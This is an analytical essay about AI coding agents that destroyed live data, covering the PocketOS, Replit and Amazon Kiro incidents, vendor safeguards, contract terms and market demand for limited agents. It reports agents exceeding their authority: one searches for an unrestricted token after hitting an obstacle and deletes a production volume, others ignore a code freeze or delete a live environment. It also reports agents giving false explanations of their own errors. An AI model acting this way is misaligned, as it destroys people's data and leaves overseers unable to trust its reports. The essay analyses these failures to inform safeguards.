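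AWS has since added a way to treat an agent differently from the person it works for. AWS says it automatically marks requests that come through the MCP servers it manages, and customers can write rules that depend on the mark. For example, a developer could be allowed to delete stored files by hand while her agent, using her account, could only read them. The course organiser's agent used Terraform and the AWS command-line program, so its requests would have carried no mark.

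### The commercial motive

Databricks, a data and AI company, announced in May 2025 that it would buy Neon, for about $1 billion according to CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World's 'Best Postgres' Tech, CEOs Explain*. The companies' main argument for the deal was that agents had created more than 80% of the databases on Neon. Databricks' *State of AI Agents*, published in January 2026, reported that agents created 0.1% of Neon's databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025, and that they now create 97% of its branches, according to SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026*.

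Neon and Databricks made these counts themselves, and they cover only activity on Neon, not databases in general, although the report's headline reads "80% of databases are built by AI agents". SiliconANGLE (2026) also referred to 80% of new databases before specifying Neon. The definition of an agent-built database is also loose. When Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, announced the purchase, he spoke of databases "spun up by code, not humans", which would include those created by ordinary scripts.

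The counts also treat a throwaway test database the same as one holding a bank's customer records. Neon lets free users have 100 projects each, and an agent may create several databases in an afternoon and never return to them. Some of the counted databases may come from services like Replit, which hosts its customers' live databases on Neon, so one person publishing an app adds one to the count. The figures are good evidence that agents have become heavy users of Neon, but it is hard to infer from them how much valuable data agents control. They also suggest the share had stopped rising by 2025, since it was already over 80% in May.

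Agents create most new Neon databases, and features that make agents safer also bring in more of them. An agent can ruin a branch, which is a copy of the database, without affecting the original. Because a branch takes half a second to create, an agent can also work on many copies at once. Databricks said it aimed to build the database platform most friendly to developers and agents, and its 2026 report presents the growth in agent-made databases as a reason to buy its database product, Lakebase.

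The companies also compete to have agents use their products. Neon's documentation includes a note asking agents to offer to install Neon's instruction files in the user's project. Prisma and Railway supply such files too. The files describe how to use a product safely, and presumably make an agent more likely to use it. Prisma also lets an agent create a temporary database with one command and no account. The database disappears after 72 hours unless the user signs up to keep it, so it suits risky experiments and is also a good way for Prisma to find customers.

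### Which designs would have stopped the PocketOS deletion

The table covers a hypothetical case in which each company hosted PocketOS's database or supplied its tools, and Crane's agent found the same kind of unrestricted token.

| Design | Effect on the agent's request | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's 48-hour wait | Accepts it, but Crane can cancel | Notice in time |
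| Railway's narrower tokens | Refuse it if the token covers only staging | Choose the scope and retire older tokens |
| Railway's MCP server | None, because the agent called the API directly | Keep other credentials away from the agent |
| Neon's protected branch | Refuses it | Pay for a plan and mark the branch |
| Supabase's read-only MCP access | None, because the agent called the API directly | Keep other credentials away from the agent |
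| Prisma's consent step | None, because the agent did not use Prisma | Limit the agent's other tools |
| Amazon's deletion protection | Refuses it until someone turns protection off | Check that it is on, and deny agents the power to change it |

Railway's wait would have let Crane cancel the deletion before the first customer reached a rental counter, because he knew of it almost at once. The wait suits a business whose customers complain quickly. But if a volume is deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the Railway customer can undo the deletion only until 5 p.m. on Sunday, so a firm that closes for the weekend could find out too late. Neon's seven days would cover a weekend or a long holiday.

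The wait also applies only to deleting the volume. An agent with the database's password can still empty every table inside it, as happened to the Supabase developer, and the customer then needs a backup because there is no deletion to cancel. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, but the customer has to set up the schedule. It also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the new delay may not cover wiping if that differs from deleting. The course organiser has the most convincing protection against this. An automatic job now restores his latest backup into a spare database every night and runs a query to check that it works, and he keeps further copies outside Terraform's control.

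Deletion protection comes closest to stopping the deletion itself. Crane's agent had identified the volume as part of staging, and a message that someone had deliberately protected it would have contradicted that. A careful agent would have stopped there, but Crane's might not have, since it had already responded to one obstacle by searching for a token.

Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Railway's changelog mentions cancelling customers' existing account-wide tokens. Any that still work may be in the files of customers who, like Crane, don't know what the tokens permit. Before giving an agent access to a project, a customer can search its files for these tokens, as Crane's agent did.

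## Who is held responsible for the loss

In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's model chose the command, Cursor's harness ran it, Railway's server carried out the deletion, and Crane had no recent backup anywhere else. What people change to prevent a repeat usually depends on whom they blame. Those who blame the agent will want it to ask before it deletes anything. Those who blame the hosting company will want narrower tokens and delayed deletion, and may not restrict the agent any further. Those who blame the customer will recommend better backups, which also puts no new limits on the agent.

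### The company that supplied the agent

Replit's chief executive, Masad, accepted the blame for the loss of Lemkin's data. He wrote on X on 20 July 2025 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Saying that a deletion should never be possible is a stronger commitment than saying that the agent should behave better, because it calls for a limit that holds even when the agent misbehaves. Replit began separating its databases within days.

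It was also unusually hard for Replit to blame anyone else, because it had supplied the agent, the harness, the database and the hosting. Only the model came from another company. PocketOS had bought these from separate companies, so each vendor could point to another's part in the loss.

### The hosting company

Crane called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they lay in the design of the service and exposed every customer with live data there. He made five demands of companies that let agents use their services:

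- confirmation of destructive operations that an agent cannot complete by itself
- tokens limited by operation, environment and resource
- backups stored apart from the data
- published commitments on how quickly the company will recover lost data
- limits enforced by the service, not only by the agent's instructions

None of these requires a more careful model.

Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News disputed the demand for confirmation before deletions. One asked where in an API anyone would type "DELETE", and another expected an agent to answer yes when asked to confirm. A third had built APIs in which the first request returns a list of what would be deleted and a code that approves only that deletion. An agent could send the code back too, so this design helps only if a person sees the list first.

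Crane has a stronger case about tokens. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, went through the steps to create a Railway token and found that even the narrowest kind can do anything within one environment. Crane could have stored his token more carefully, but Railway did not offer one limited to what he needed.

### The tool's safety claims

Crane also blamed Cursor for advertising protection it did not provide. He quoted its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging a production environment. He argued that he had followed such companies' advice to developers by using a flagship model and written rules.

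The Daily WTF replied that the documentation clearly states the limits of these guardrails. By its account, Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools, and asks for approval before using tools from other companies' MCP servers unless the user has put them on an approved list. But Crane's agent sent the request from the shell, which is one of Cursor's own tools, rather than through Railway's MCP server, so on this reading the guardrails should have applied.

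The disagreement depends on whether Crane had allowed shell commands to run automatically, a setting he does not mention. If he had, he had turned off a safeguard that he later complained about; otherwise, Cursor's guardrail failed. Cursor has not publicly resolved the question. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a statement. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article.

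### The user

Most of the replies to Crane on Hacker News blamed him. They criticised him for giving an agent access to live data, not learning how Railway's backups worked, and admitting no mistake of his own. The Reddit developer got a similar reception, although he had admitted that he was "not properly using GitHub", according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The article's title is one commenter's advice, and following it would mean giving up coding agents.

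The critics are right that customers should keep backups, which are cheap, familiar and useful against many other accidents. They are less convincing when they blame customers for not knowing things they had no good way to know, such as what Crane's token could do. One person replied to Crane's critics that "at some point you have to trust vendors". The case for blaming the user is even weaker for Replit's customers, many of whom chose the product because they cannot judge a database command.

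The Daily WTF faulted PocketOS as well as Railway and the model. The PocketOS failures it listed included weak handling of keys and reliance on one company for both hosting and backups.

Knowing who was at fault may not be enough to find the best remedy. One Hacker News user thought Crane was much more to blame than Railway, but still wanted hosting companies to hold deleted data for a few hours, because storage is cheap and people will always delete things by accident. That seems right, since Railway could protect every customer with one change to its API, while each customer would otherwise have had to discover the danger separately.

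### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon makes the coding agent Kiro, and its own engineers use it. When a Kiro session preceded an outage, Amazon blamed the engineer.

*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (Financial Times, February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud-cost tool in mid-December 2025 began when Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval before making changes, as they normally would. Several employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant.

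Amazon told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. On 20 February Amazon published a statement attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to the account, was wrong and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had enquired about it.

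Amazon's answers about the earlier outage are harder to follow. It had told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the earlier incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both answers could be accurate if the earlier incident involved only an internal system, but Amazon did not explain the difference.

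TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, so Amazon's account is compatible with the employees'. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and if the employees are right, Kiro chose to carry it out. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but few engineers would delete a live system to fix a minor bug. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish figures that would allow a comparison.

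Both sides may also have had motives for their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro, so it gains from blaming access controls. Some of its employees doubted the AI tools, and the company was tracking progress toward its target of having 80% of developers use AI for coding every week.

Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access and staff training, a stricter remedy than its explanation might suggest. The review limits what an agent can do through an engineer's account, because a second person must now approve the access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

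A second dispute followed in March, when Amazon's retail website had several outages. No published account describes the outages as destructive mistakes, but the dispute shows that review rules can be contested. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Fortune also reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a meeting document, and that a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" was missing from the later one.

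Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. However, NDTV relays a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" in which every change to 335 critical systems needs two reviews. If that report is accurate, the rule applies whether or not AI was used, so Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still reviewing AI-assisted changes more closely.

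At least one Amazon team now seems to use agents cautiously in production. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the servers behind Kiro. About 97% of its tool calls only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. In one night-time incident, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer decided how to respond.

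### What the contracts say

The standard terms of the agent companies leave nearly all of the loss with the customer. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who turns on automatic execution of code accepts all the risks, including data loss and system outages. Cursor also excludes liability for lost profits and caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous six months. Companies that have negotiated their own agreement with Cursor follow that instead.

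Suppose the teapot shop's owner pays $20 a month for such a tool, and its agent deletes her orders. She pays a contractor $2,000 to reconstruct them and loses $3,000 in profit. The terms exclude the lost profit. Even if she showed that the company was responsible for the contractor's bill, she could recover at most $120, unless the law where she lives overrides the cap.

At least one of these clauses came before the famous incidents. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that Cursor warned users in June 2025 that they bear all risks of relying on its suggestions. Lemkin lost his data the following month.

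Replit's terms of August 2026 are at least as strict. According to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, customers must take disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions unless they opt out within 30 days. In the passages ConductAtlas quotes, Replit disclaims liability for direct and indirect damages and tells customers that they use the service "entirely at your own risk".

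Under a separate document on shared responsibility, Replit is responsible for the harness and for backing up published apps and the databases it manages. The customer is responsible for the instructions, for reviewing the agent's code and for approving sensitive actions such as publishing. By this division, an owner who approves dropping a column of phone numbers is responsible for that mistake. If Replit's backup then turned out to be missing, Replit would have failed to meet its own responsibility, but under its terms she would still have little claim to compensation. Masad's view that a deletion "should never be possible" is a promise about design, and the contract does not require Replit to pay if the design fails.

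Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and ConductAtlas quotes a cap identical to Cursor's. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compared the consumer terms of four AI products, including Claude and ChatGPT, and found that all of them implicitly leave the risk with the user. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

### Lawsuits and insurance

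Crane wrote the day after the deletion that he had contacted lawyers, but Railway recovered his data soon afterwards. No lawsuit over an agent's deletion seems to have become public. One possible explanation is the contracts, since few people would sue when they can recover only $120. Arbitration is also usually private, so some disputes may have ended without becoming public. A customer might do better to argue that the company's advertising was misleading, as Crane's complaint about Cursor implies, since consumer law in some places limits what a contract can exclude.

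Insurance could cover part of the customer's loss, depending on the policy. A policy that pays only after an attack would not cover a destructive mistake. One that covers accidental loss of data might, unless it excludes losses caused by AI. The shop's owner would need to ask her insurer whether she is covered if an agent she authorised to use her computer deletes her records by mistake. An insurer that agreed to cover this might insist on separate backups or restricted credentials, which would give her a financial reason to limit the agent before anything went wrong.

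### Who has a reason to want limits

Suppose one customer in 10,000 loses $50,000 to a destructive mistake each year. The average loss is $5 per customer. If the agent's vendor owes each victim at most $120, its average liability is about one cent per customer. A safeguard that halved the losses would save customers $2.50 each and the vendor about half a cent. If it cost $1 per customer, customers would want it, but liability alone would give the vendor no reason to build it.

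The vendor might still build a safeguard to attract customers or protect its reputation. A safeguard attracts customers only if they know about the danger when they choose a product, and Crane learned what his token could do only after the deletion. Concern for reputation brings a faster response, but not in every case. Lemkin had a large audience, and Replit's chief executive answered him in public within days. Railway's chief executive also replied to Crane on X. None of the published accounts include a public response from Anthropic to the Reddit developer's loss.

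Reputational damage can also fade quickly. On 25 April, Crane urged readers to reconsider using Railway. Two days later, with his data recovered, he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service and tools. When commenters blame the user, as most did with Crane and the Reddit developer, the vendor may lose no money and little goodwill.

Amazon was using its own tool, Kiro, so it could not pass the cost of the outage on to a customer. It insisted that AI was not the cause, but nevertheless required a second person to approve access to production.

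## What customers bought and vendors sold after the incidents

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025. He was building on Replit again within months, and he has since given much of his company's work to agents that run there. Few customers have described in such detail what they did after a destructive mistake.

### Lemkin's return to Replit

Lemkin called the agent "rogue" and vowed never to trust it again, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs. SFist reports that on 20 July, three days after the deletion, he praised Replit's changes as "mega improvements". He also warned other users to find out exactly what data an agent can touch, "because they will touch it". A few days later he told Fortune that vibe-coded apps would eventually be good enough for many commercial uses but were "not quite there today".

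In a longer assessment published soon after the deletion, SaaStr gave Replit "kudos (mostly)" and advised companies to use vibe coding for prototypes and non-critical apps but keep their usual methods for systems the business depends on. It also recommended giving agents few permissions at first and adding more as they prove reliable.

By about November, 125 days after he started vibe coding, Lemkin had more than ten live apps on Replit, which people had used over 750,000 times, according to SaaStr (2025). He described the agent as part of his team, and in a later post on SaaStr he called himself "a mass convert". He attributed the July failure to starting with too complex an app and to the agent still being immature. Both explanations give customers a reason to try again, since they can start with something simpler and the vendor keeps improving the agent.

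Lemkin reported these figures himself, and they measure uses, not paying customers. Losing data would also do less harm to these apps than to a database of business contacts. The most popular one estimates what a startup is worth, and could keep doing so even if it lost all its past results.

By May 2026 Lemkin's agents had riskier jobs. SaaStr, which had about 20 staff five years earlier, was running with three people and more than 20 agents. SaaStr says one agent, 10K, sent an email campaign to 331 investors, and another, QBee, dealt with over 100 event sponsors. The two cost about $257 a month in Replit fees, which Lemkin compares with $140,000 a year for a mediocre marketing manager. He estimates that three such agents cost $3,000 to $4,000 a month, including the time he and his colleagues spend on them. With savings like these, a customer who had recovered his data and lost a few days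 of work had little financial reason to avoid Replit.

Lemkin chose Replit over a command-line agent because databases, hosting, backups and logins come built in. With a command-line agent, he would have to decide how to set those up himself. Crane had to make some of those decisions for PocketOS, and one of them left a powerful token in a file.

Lemkin has a business interest beyond being a customer, because SaaStr earns money from events for software companies. SaaStr reports that Replit's chief executive and president both attended its May event. Masad also appeared on stage with Lemkin to discuss the agents.

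### Which limits he kept

Lemkin's agents have made less serious mistakes since. In April 2026, an agent that listed the ten best sessions at his event stopped reading after 50 sessions, so it left out one by his colleague Amelia. When they asked why, it first blamed the service that supplied the data, and replied that it didn't know only when they pressed it, according to SaaStr. No data was lost, so the mistake wasn't destructive, but the false explanation resembles what Replit's agent had told him about rollback. Lemkin responded by recommending daily checks of every agent's output.

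SaaStr was then in an "agent freeze", a pause on deploying new agents until after the event in May. Lemkin broke it himself when the head of Vector, an advertising tool, offered to set up the product personally. It was live 15 minutes later. The freeze did not restrict what SaaStr's existing agents could do.

Soon after the event, Lemkin concluded that too many guardrails are as dangerous as too few. His app for grading startups' pitch decks had begun giving most of them failing grades. Whenever it misread a deck, for example by mistaking projected revenue for current revenue, he had added another rule to its prompt. By the fourteenth rule, the agent was returning "no data" for almost any deck that contained both figures. The app stored "no data" as zero, which led to failing grades. According to SaaStr, 88 of the last 305 submissions failed to complete, and 53% of the rest received an F.

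This is good evidence against giving an agent more and more instructions, which can conflict with one another and with the task, but weak evidence against limiting its access. If SaaStr's database refused every deletion that came from the app, the agent would still grade pitch decks as before.

Lemkin's plans for a finance agent kept some limits and dropped others. He wanted a separate agent with tighter guardrails because it would handle more sensitive data. Amelia instead added finance to 10K, the marketing agent, because 10K already had the company's sales records. An agent that emails hundreds of people could then also see the company's unpaid invoices. Lemkin still intended to keep any action that could lose money permanently, such as a bank transfer, on a "short leash", but to let the agent act more freely where mistakes were recoverable, such as sending a duplicate reminder. He also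 wanted to give an agent read-only access to SaaStr's bank accounts, but the service he was trying to use was designed for agents that charge people.

By July 2026 he had connected Claude to his Replit agents. According to SaaStr, Claude generated the advertisements for an event and passed the audience to Vector, and he only had to "hit publish". That left one confirmation step, just before the advertisements went public.

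### PocketOS and other customers

Crane first criticised Railway and then praised it, but neither statement shows whether PocketOS kept paying Railway or Cursor. Even if PocketOS stayed with Railway, that would not prove that Crane was satisfied, because moving a live database to another host is risky, especially for a small firm.

*Audit Agents by 'Would You Buy?' Not Just Prose Quality*, apparently a machine-written summary of a SaaStr episode, cites the loss at PocketOS and advises builders to assume that agents will delete live databases. It recommends building on "contained platforms" such as Replit and Lovable, which supply the database, logins and hosting together. It also says that people had deleted SaaStr's own website database three times. The summary may not report the episode accurately, but the advice fits Lemkin's stated reasons for using Replit.

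Some customers did restrict their agents. The course organiser who lost two and a half years of students' work stopped letting agents run Terraform, and Amazon required a second person to approve access to production. These restrictions apply to live systems, and agents can still write code.

The food delivery company iFood confines its coding agents from the start of each job. According to OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories*, the company's platform has completed more than 25,000 runs at an average cost of four cents. An ordinary program copies the code into an isolated sandbox and creates a separate line of work. The agent makes its changes there, and another ordinary step publishes them as a merge request, a proposal to add them to the main code. Nobody has to approve commands along the way, because the agent works on a copy.

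The agent can also use services outside the sandbox, including Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's programs across many servers. How safe it is there depends on what iFood's credentials allow it to do. OpenAI's account of the platform doesn't specify those permissions where it lists the services.

iFood runs GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that did worst in OpenAI's overwriting test. It chose Luna for its balance of intelligence, efficiency and speed. That is a reasonable choice if a bad run can only spoil a copy that iFood was going to discard anyway.

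Replit, which buys its models from other companies, also seems to have put other qualities ahead of restraint. In October 2026 Masad said it had dropped Anthropic's models for OpenAI's, citing cost, the partnership and better performance at building apps from scratch. He did not mention restraint. Cadena 3's *Replit deja de colaborar con Anthropic* reports his remarks, along with a denial by people close to the Anthropic partnership that it had ended. One of the models he praised was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had found slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to overwrite users' work. Replit has less need for a restrained model now that its agent can't reach the live database.

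### Replit's revenue after the deletion

Annualized revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In September 2025 Replit raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion and reported annualized revenue of $150 million, up from $10 million at the end of 2024, according to *The Declaration That Shocked Silicon Valley* (2025). The other figures in the table are estimates by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, and come from Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* and *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026).

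| Date | Replit's annualized revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $106 million | Sacra's estimate |
| September 2025 | $150 million | Replit's own |
| October 2025 | $253 million | Sacra's estimate |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | Sacra's estimate |
| April 2026 | $525 million | Sacra's estimate |

Replit's own figure falls between the estimates for July and October, which is some reason to trust those estimates. If they are right, Replit's revenue grew about fivefold in the nine months after the deletion. In March 2026 it raised $400 million at a $9 billion valuation (Bowden, 2026, *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*). *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (20VC, 2026), a podcast episode from April, described the company as on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, but that was a target. Masad declined to give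 a current figure when he spoke in October, so outsiders still have to rely on estimates.

Other companies that sell coding agents also grew. Lovable, Replit's closest rival, reached $600 million in annualized revenue in September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Vibe Coding Hits a $600M Milestone With Lovable* (2026). Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had passed $1 billion the same month.

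### Why growth does not show that the incidents had no effect

Nobody knows how fast Replit would have grown without the deletion. Suppose the bad publicity cost it a fifth of the revenue it would otherwise have added between July and October 2025. Without that loss, its revenue would have reached about $290 million instead of $253 million. Revenue would have more than doubled either way, so the growth alone doesn't show whether Replit lost that much.

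Lovable is the obvious company to compare with Replit, since no widely publicized deletion has involved its agent. Asplund estimates that Lovable's revenue grew about 36-fold in 2025 and Replit's about 19-fold. But Lovable started from a smaller base, which makes a large multiple easier to reach. The two also compete for the same customers, so Lovable may have gained some that Replit lost because of the incident, which would make the gap in their growth larger than the damage to Replit.

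Replit also began selling through Microsoft's marketplace for business software in July 2025, the month of the deletion, and through Google's in September, according to Asplund. Large companies often prefer to buy through a supplier they already use, so the marketplaces could have raised sales enough to hide the effect of the bad publicity.

Annualized revenue can also grow while many customers leave, as long as others replace them. Masad told Lemkin on stage that the industry had brought in revenue by promising that one prompt could build anything, but that a huge number of users gave up and never returned. He was talking about disappointment with the product, not about deletions. Replit's monthly cancellations for the summer of 2025 would be more informative, especially if the company had asked departing customers why they left.

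The incident may have helped sales in the long run by hastening the safeguards. Masad said enterprise contracts made up about 2% of Replit's revenue in 2025 and about 15% in 2026. Security staff at large companies usually examine a product before the company buys it, and they would find it hard to approve an agent with free access to the only copy of the live data. Replit probably could not have won many of those contracts without separate databases. In the same talk, Masad argued that agents need a suitable "habitat", with sandboxing, recovery from errors and control over what they are authorised to do.

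Asplund reports that business users at Coinbase, Zillow and Mercedes-Benz use Replit for internal tools and prototypes, which is close to what SaaStr recommended after the deletion. A firm that limits Replit to such work may be spending more on it each month and still be wary of giving it access to customer records.

### Company surveys

Counting firms avoids some of the problems with revenue, since one large customer cannot offset the departure of many small ones. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That rise is hard to reconcile with a general retreat by large companies after the Replit and PocketOS deletions, which were both in the news before the later survey appeared. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the trend, but a 13-point increase is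 substantial.

The 40% figure does not measure how much freedom the agents have. An insurer that expands its use of agents counts as scaling whether they only read claims and draft replies or can change customers' policies without approval. If a database loss led an insurer to switch from the second arrangement to the first, the figure would stay the same, even though the switch would show demand for bounded agents.

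Surveys that ask about limits on agents have mostly reached individual developers. Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests, and Prasakis asked whether they use a sandbox. In many companies, someone else chooses the product and sets its permissions, and that person may be more or less cautious than the developers.

A survey of buyers would be more useful if it asked whether a firm had withdrawn a permission from an agent in the past year, and whether it had since restored it, than if it asked whether managers worry about agents deleting data. Most managers would probably say they worry, because saying so commits them to nothing, and a company that sells security software would have a reason to ask that question and publish the answer. SaaStr would have reported a restriction in April 2026, during its agent freeze, but perhaps not in July.

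### Replit Missions

While some customers were adding limits, vendors were developing agents that need less supervision. Automatic approval had already replaced many confirmation prompts. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, published in October, Masad (2026) envisioned companies in which people choose the direction and agents do the work. Three weeks later, Replit began selling a product built on that idea.

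According to Replit (2026), a Missions customer states an outcome and sets a budget and boundaries, and a "swarm" of agents then plans, builds, tests and revises until it achieves the outcome. The goal can be as open as "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers", leaving the agents to find an industry and a sales method. During setup, the program prompts the customer to specify what counts as success, such as whether a paid trial is enough or a signed annual contract is required.

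The answers to those questions limit the agents' goal more precisely than usual. In an ordinary session, the model decides when the work is finished. Here the customer has defined the result in advance, although an agent may still have to judge whether it has been achieved.

A budget stops the agents when the money runs out. This protects the customer from a large bill but does little to prevent destructive mistakes, because deleting data costs very little. Crane's agent deleted his database with a single request, and a mission with a $3,000 budget could do the same damage in its first minute.

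The customer's boundaries matter more. If Replit's servers refuse any action outside a boundary, it holds even when an agent misunderstands the task. An agent can violate a boundary it receives only as an instruction, as one did with Lemkin's code freeze. A customer can test whether the servers enforce a boundary by setting one in a spare project and asking the agents to cross it.

Replit's own example is DataCat, a program for monitoring its apps. Agents built it in two days within a $3,000 budget and tested it against goals for speed and reliability. DataCat was a new system, so it held little existing data for the agents to destroy. Replit also advertises Missions for replacing old software, which usually means moving years of live records to a new system. DataCat's success is weak evidence that a swarm can do that safely.

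Winning customers is risky for a different reason. Suppose the owner of the teapot shop asks for ten wholesale customers and sets a budget of $500. The agents email 400 cafés and offer them all a 40% discount, at which she would lose money on every teapot. They have stayed within the budget and deleted nothing, but she can't unsend the emails. She could set a boundary requiring her approval for every message, but approving 400 messages would bring back the fatigue that automatic approval was meant to reduce. It would be better for her to approve the offer and the list of recipients once.

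### Similar products and what they limit

Factory, another maker of coding agents, sold agents this way before Replit did. By July 2026 it had a feature called Missions, in which the user and the agent define the features, milestones and measures of success together, and the agents start only after the user approves the plan.

GitLab, which hosts code for software teams, offers a /goal command that lets a user give an agent an objective. The agent plans the work, carries it out and checks the result, and a separate judge decides whether it has reached the goal. The user can pause or redirect the agent at any time. GitLab can also run agents on a schedule, as often as every 15 minutes. Another of its agents takes requests from the messaging service Slack and acts with the permissions of the person who asked, so the same task gives it far more access when a senior engineer asks than when an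 intern does.

Outside programming, Perplexity introduced AI agents called "teammates" in November 2026 for subscribers who pay $200 a month. The agents work around the clock, can assign tasks to one another, and notify the user when there is a decision to make, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*. The user relies on the agents to recognise which decisions belong to the user, and Crane's agent did not recognise that deleting a volume was Crane's decision.

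Replit sold better database recovery in the same plan that let customers run more agents at once. ChangeRadar's *Replit*, a page from a service that tracks software prices, listed two paid plans for individuals and small teams in August 2026. The Core plan cost $20 a month and allowed two agents to run in parallel. The Pro plan cost $95 a month and allowed ten, and only the Pro plan advertised 28 days of database rollbacks. With the Pro plan, the shop owner who approved dropping the phone column and noticed two weeks later could have recovered her customers' numbers.

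## Do incidents durably raise demand for bounded agents?

Replit's agent can no longer change customers' live databases, but Replit also sells swarms of agents that pursue open-ended goals. People can therefore cite Replit as evidence for or against the view that incidents lead to tighter limits.

The argument that incidents durably raise demand for bounded agents has four premises:

1. Buyers learn of incidents and trace them to agents that had too much freedom.
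2. They then ask for limits on the agent.
3. Vendors supply the limits and keep them in place.
4. Buyers still prefer limited agents when freer ones do more work.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They are writing about AI in general, though, not about what buyers do after a particular loss.

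Demand for a limit counts as durable here if vendors still switch the limit on by default, or customers still ask for it, a year after the incident and after better models have arrived. A year gives the news time to fade, and better models weaken the original reason for caution. Of the three main incidents, only the Replit deletion of July 2025 is old enough for this test. The PocketOS incident will be a year old in April 2027.

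### What buyers blame

News of the incidents spreads widely. The Reddit developer's post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to Infobae. @IT retold the Replit deletion fifteen months after it happened, and also described Docker's series "Coding Agent Horror Stories", which sorts incidents from October 2024 to February 2026 into six categories. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a reason to keep publicizing such incidents.

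But many people who hear of an incident blame something other than the agent's freedom. Much of the Reddit thread was about the developer's missing remote copy. Tom's Hardware used Baude's loss as a lesson in backing up important files, and TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup system for the loss of *The Challenge*. In *Limit the Blast Radius* (Voice of the DBA, 2026), Steve Jones, who writes for database administrators, attributes the PocketOS deletion to "a system design that had a hole in it" and adds that people make the same type of mistake.

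A missing backup explains why a loss is permanent, but not why the agent could delete the data. The flaw Jones describes was an API call that could change both staging and production, so he also blames excessive access. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, since people do trace incidents to what the agent could access but seldom blame an open-ended goal.

### What they ask for

After its loss, SaaStr wrote that "Environment Isolation is Non-Negotiable" and that a person should have to explicitly authorise any access to production and approve any destructive action. Another Replit customer, in *Development Database?*, reported feeling "a bit nervous" whenever the agent pushed changes to a database with live data. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, published after the PocketOS deletion, advised limiting tokens by environment and by action, "so an everyday key cannot delete".

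Other customers have asked for limits to be removed. In *Go back to unified Database*, ericgurr wanted to return to a single database because Replit's agent could no longer correct errors in the live one. The agent suggested removing the development database, but another user advised against it. ericgurr decided to correct the live records by hand.

This case weakens the premise less than it first appears to, because the customer accepted the limit once somebody explained it. But accepting a limit is weaker evidence of demand than asking for one. The strongest evidence of continuing demand is Boudreaux's *Run mode not respected*, a June 2026 complaint that Cursor had changed a setting for approving actions. The customer warned that ignoring security settings "could result in company policy decisions to terminate". The complaint did not involve a deletion, though, and the company may have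 had its policy before any agent made the news. It therefore shows that some buyers want limits, but not that incidents made them want limits more.

### Whether vendors keep the limits

Replit's restriction on its agent is the best support for the third premise. Other vendors have added limits too. Cursor now keeps its read-only Ask mode inside a read-only sandbox even if the customer has chosen "Run everything". Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. Administrators can add their own rules that apply even when a user in the company asks for the action.

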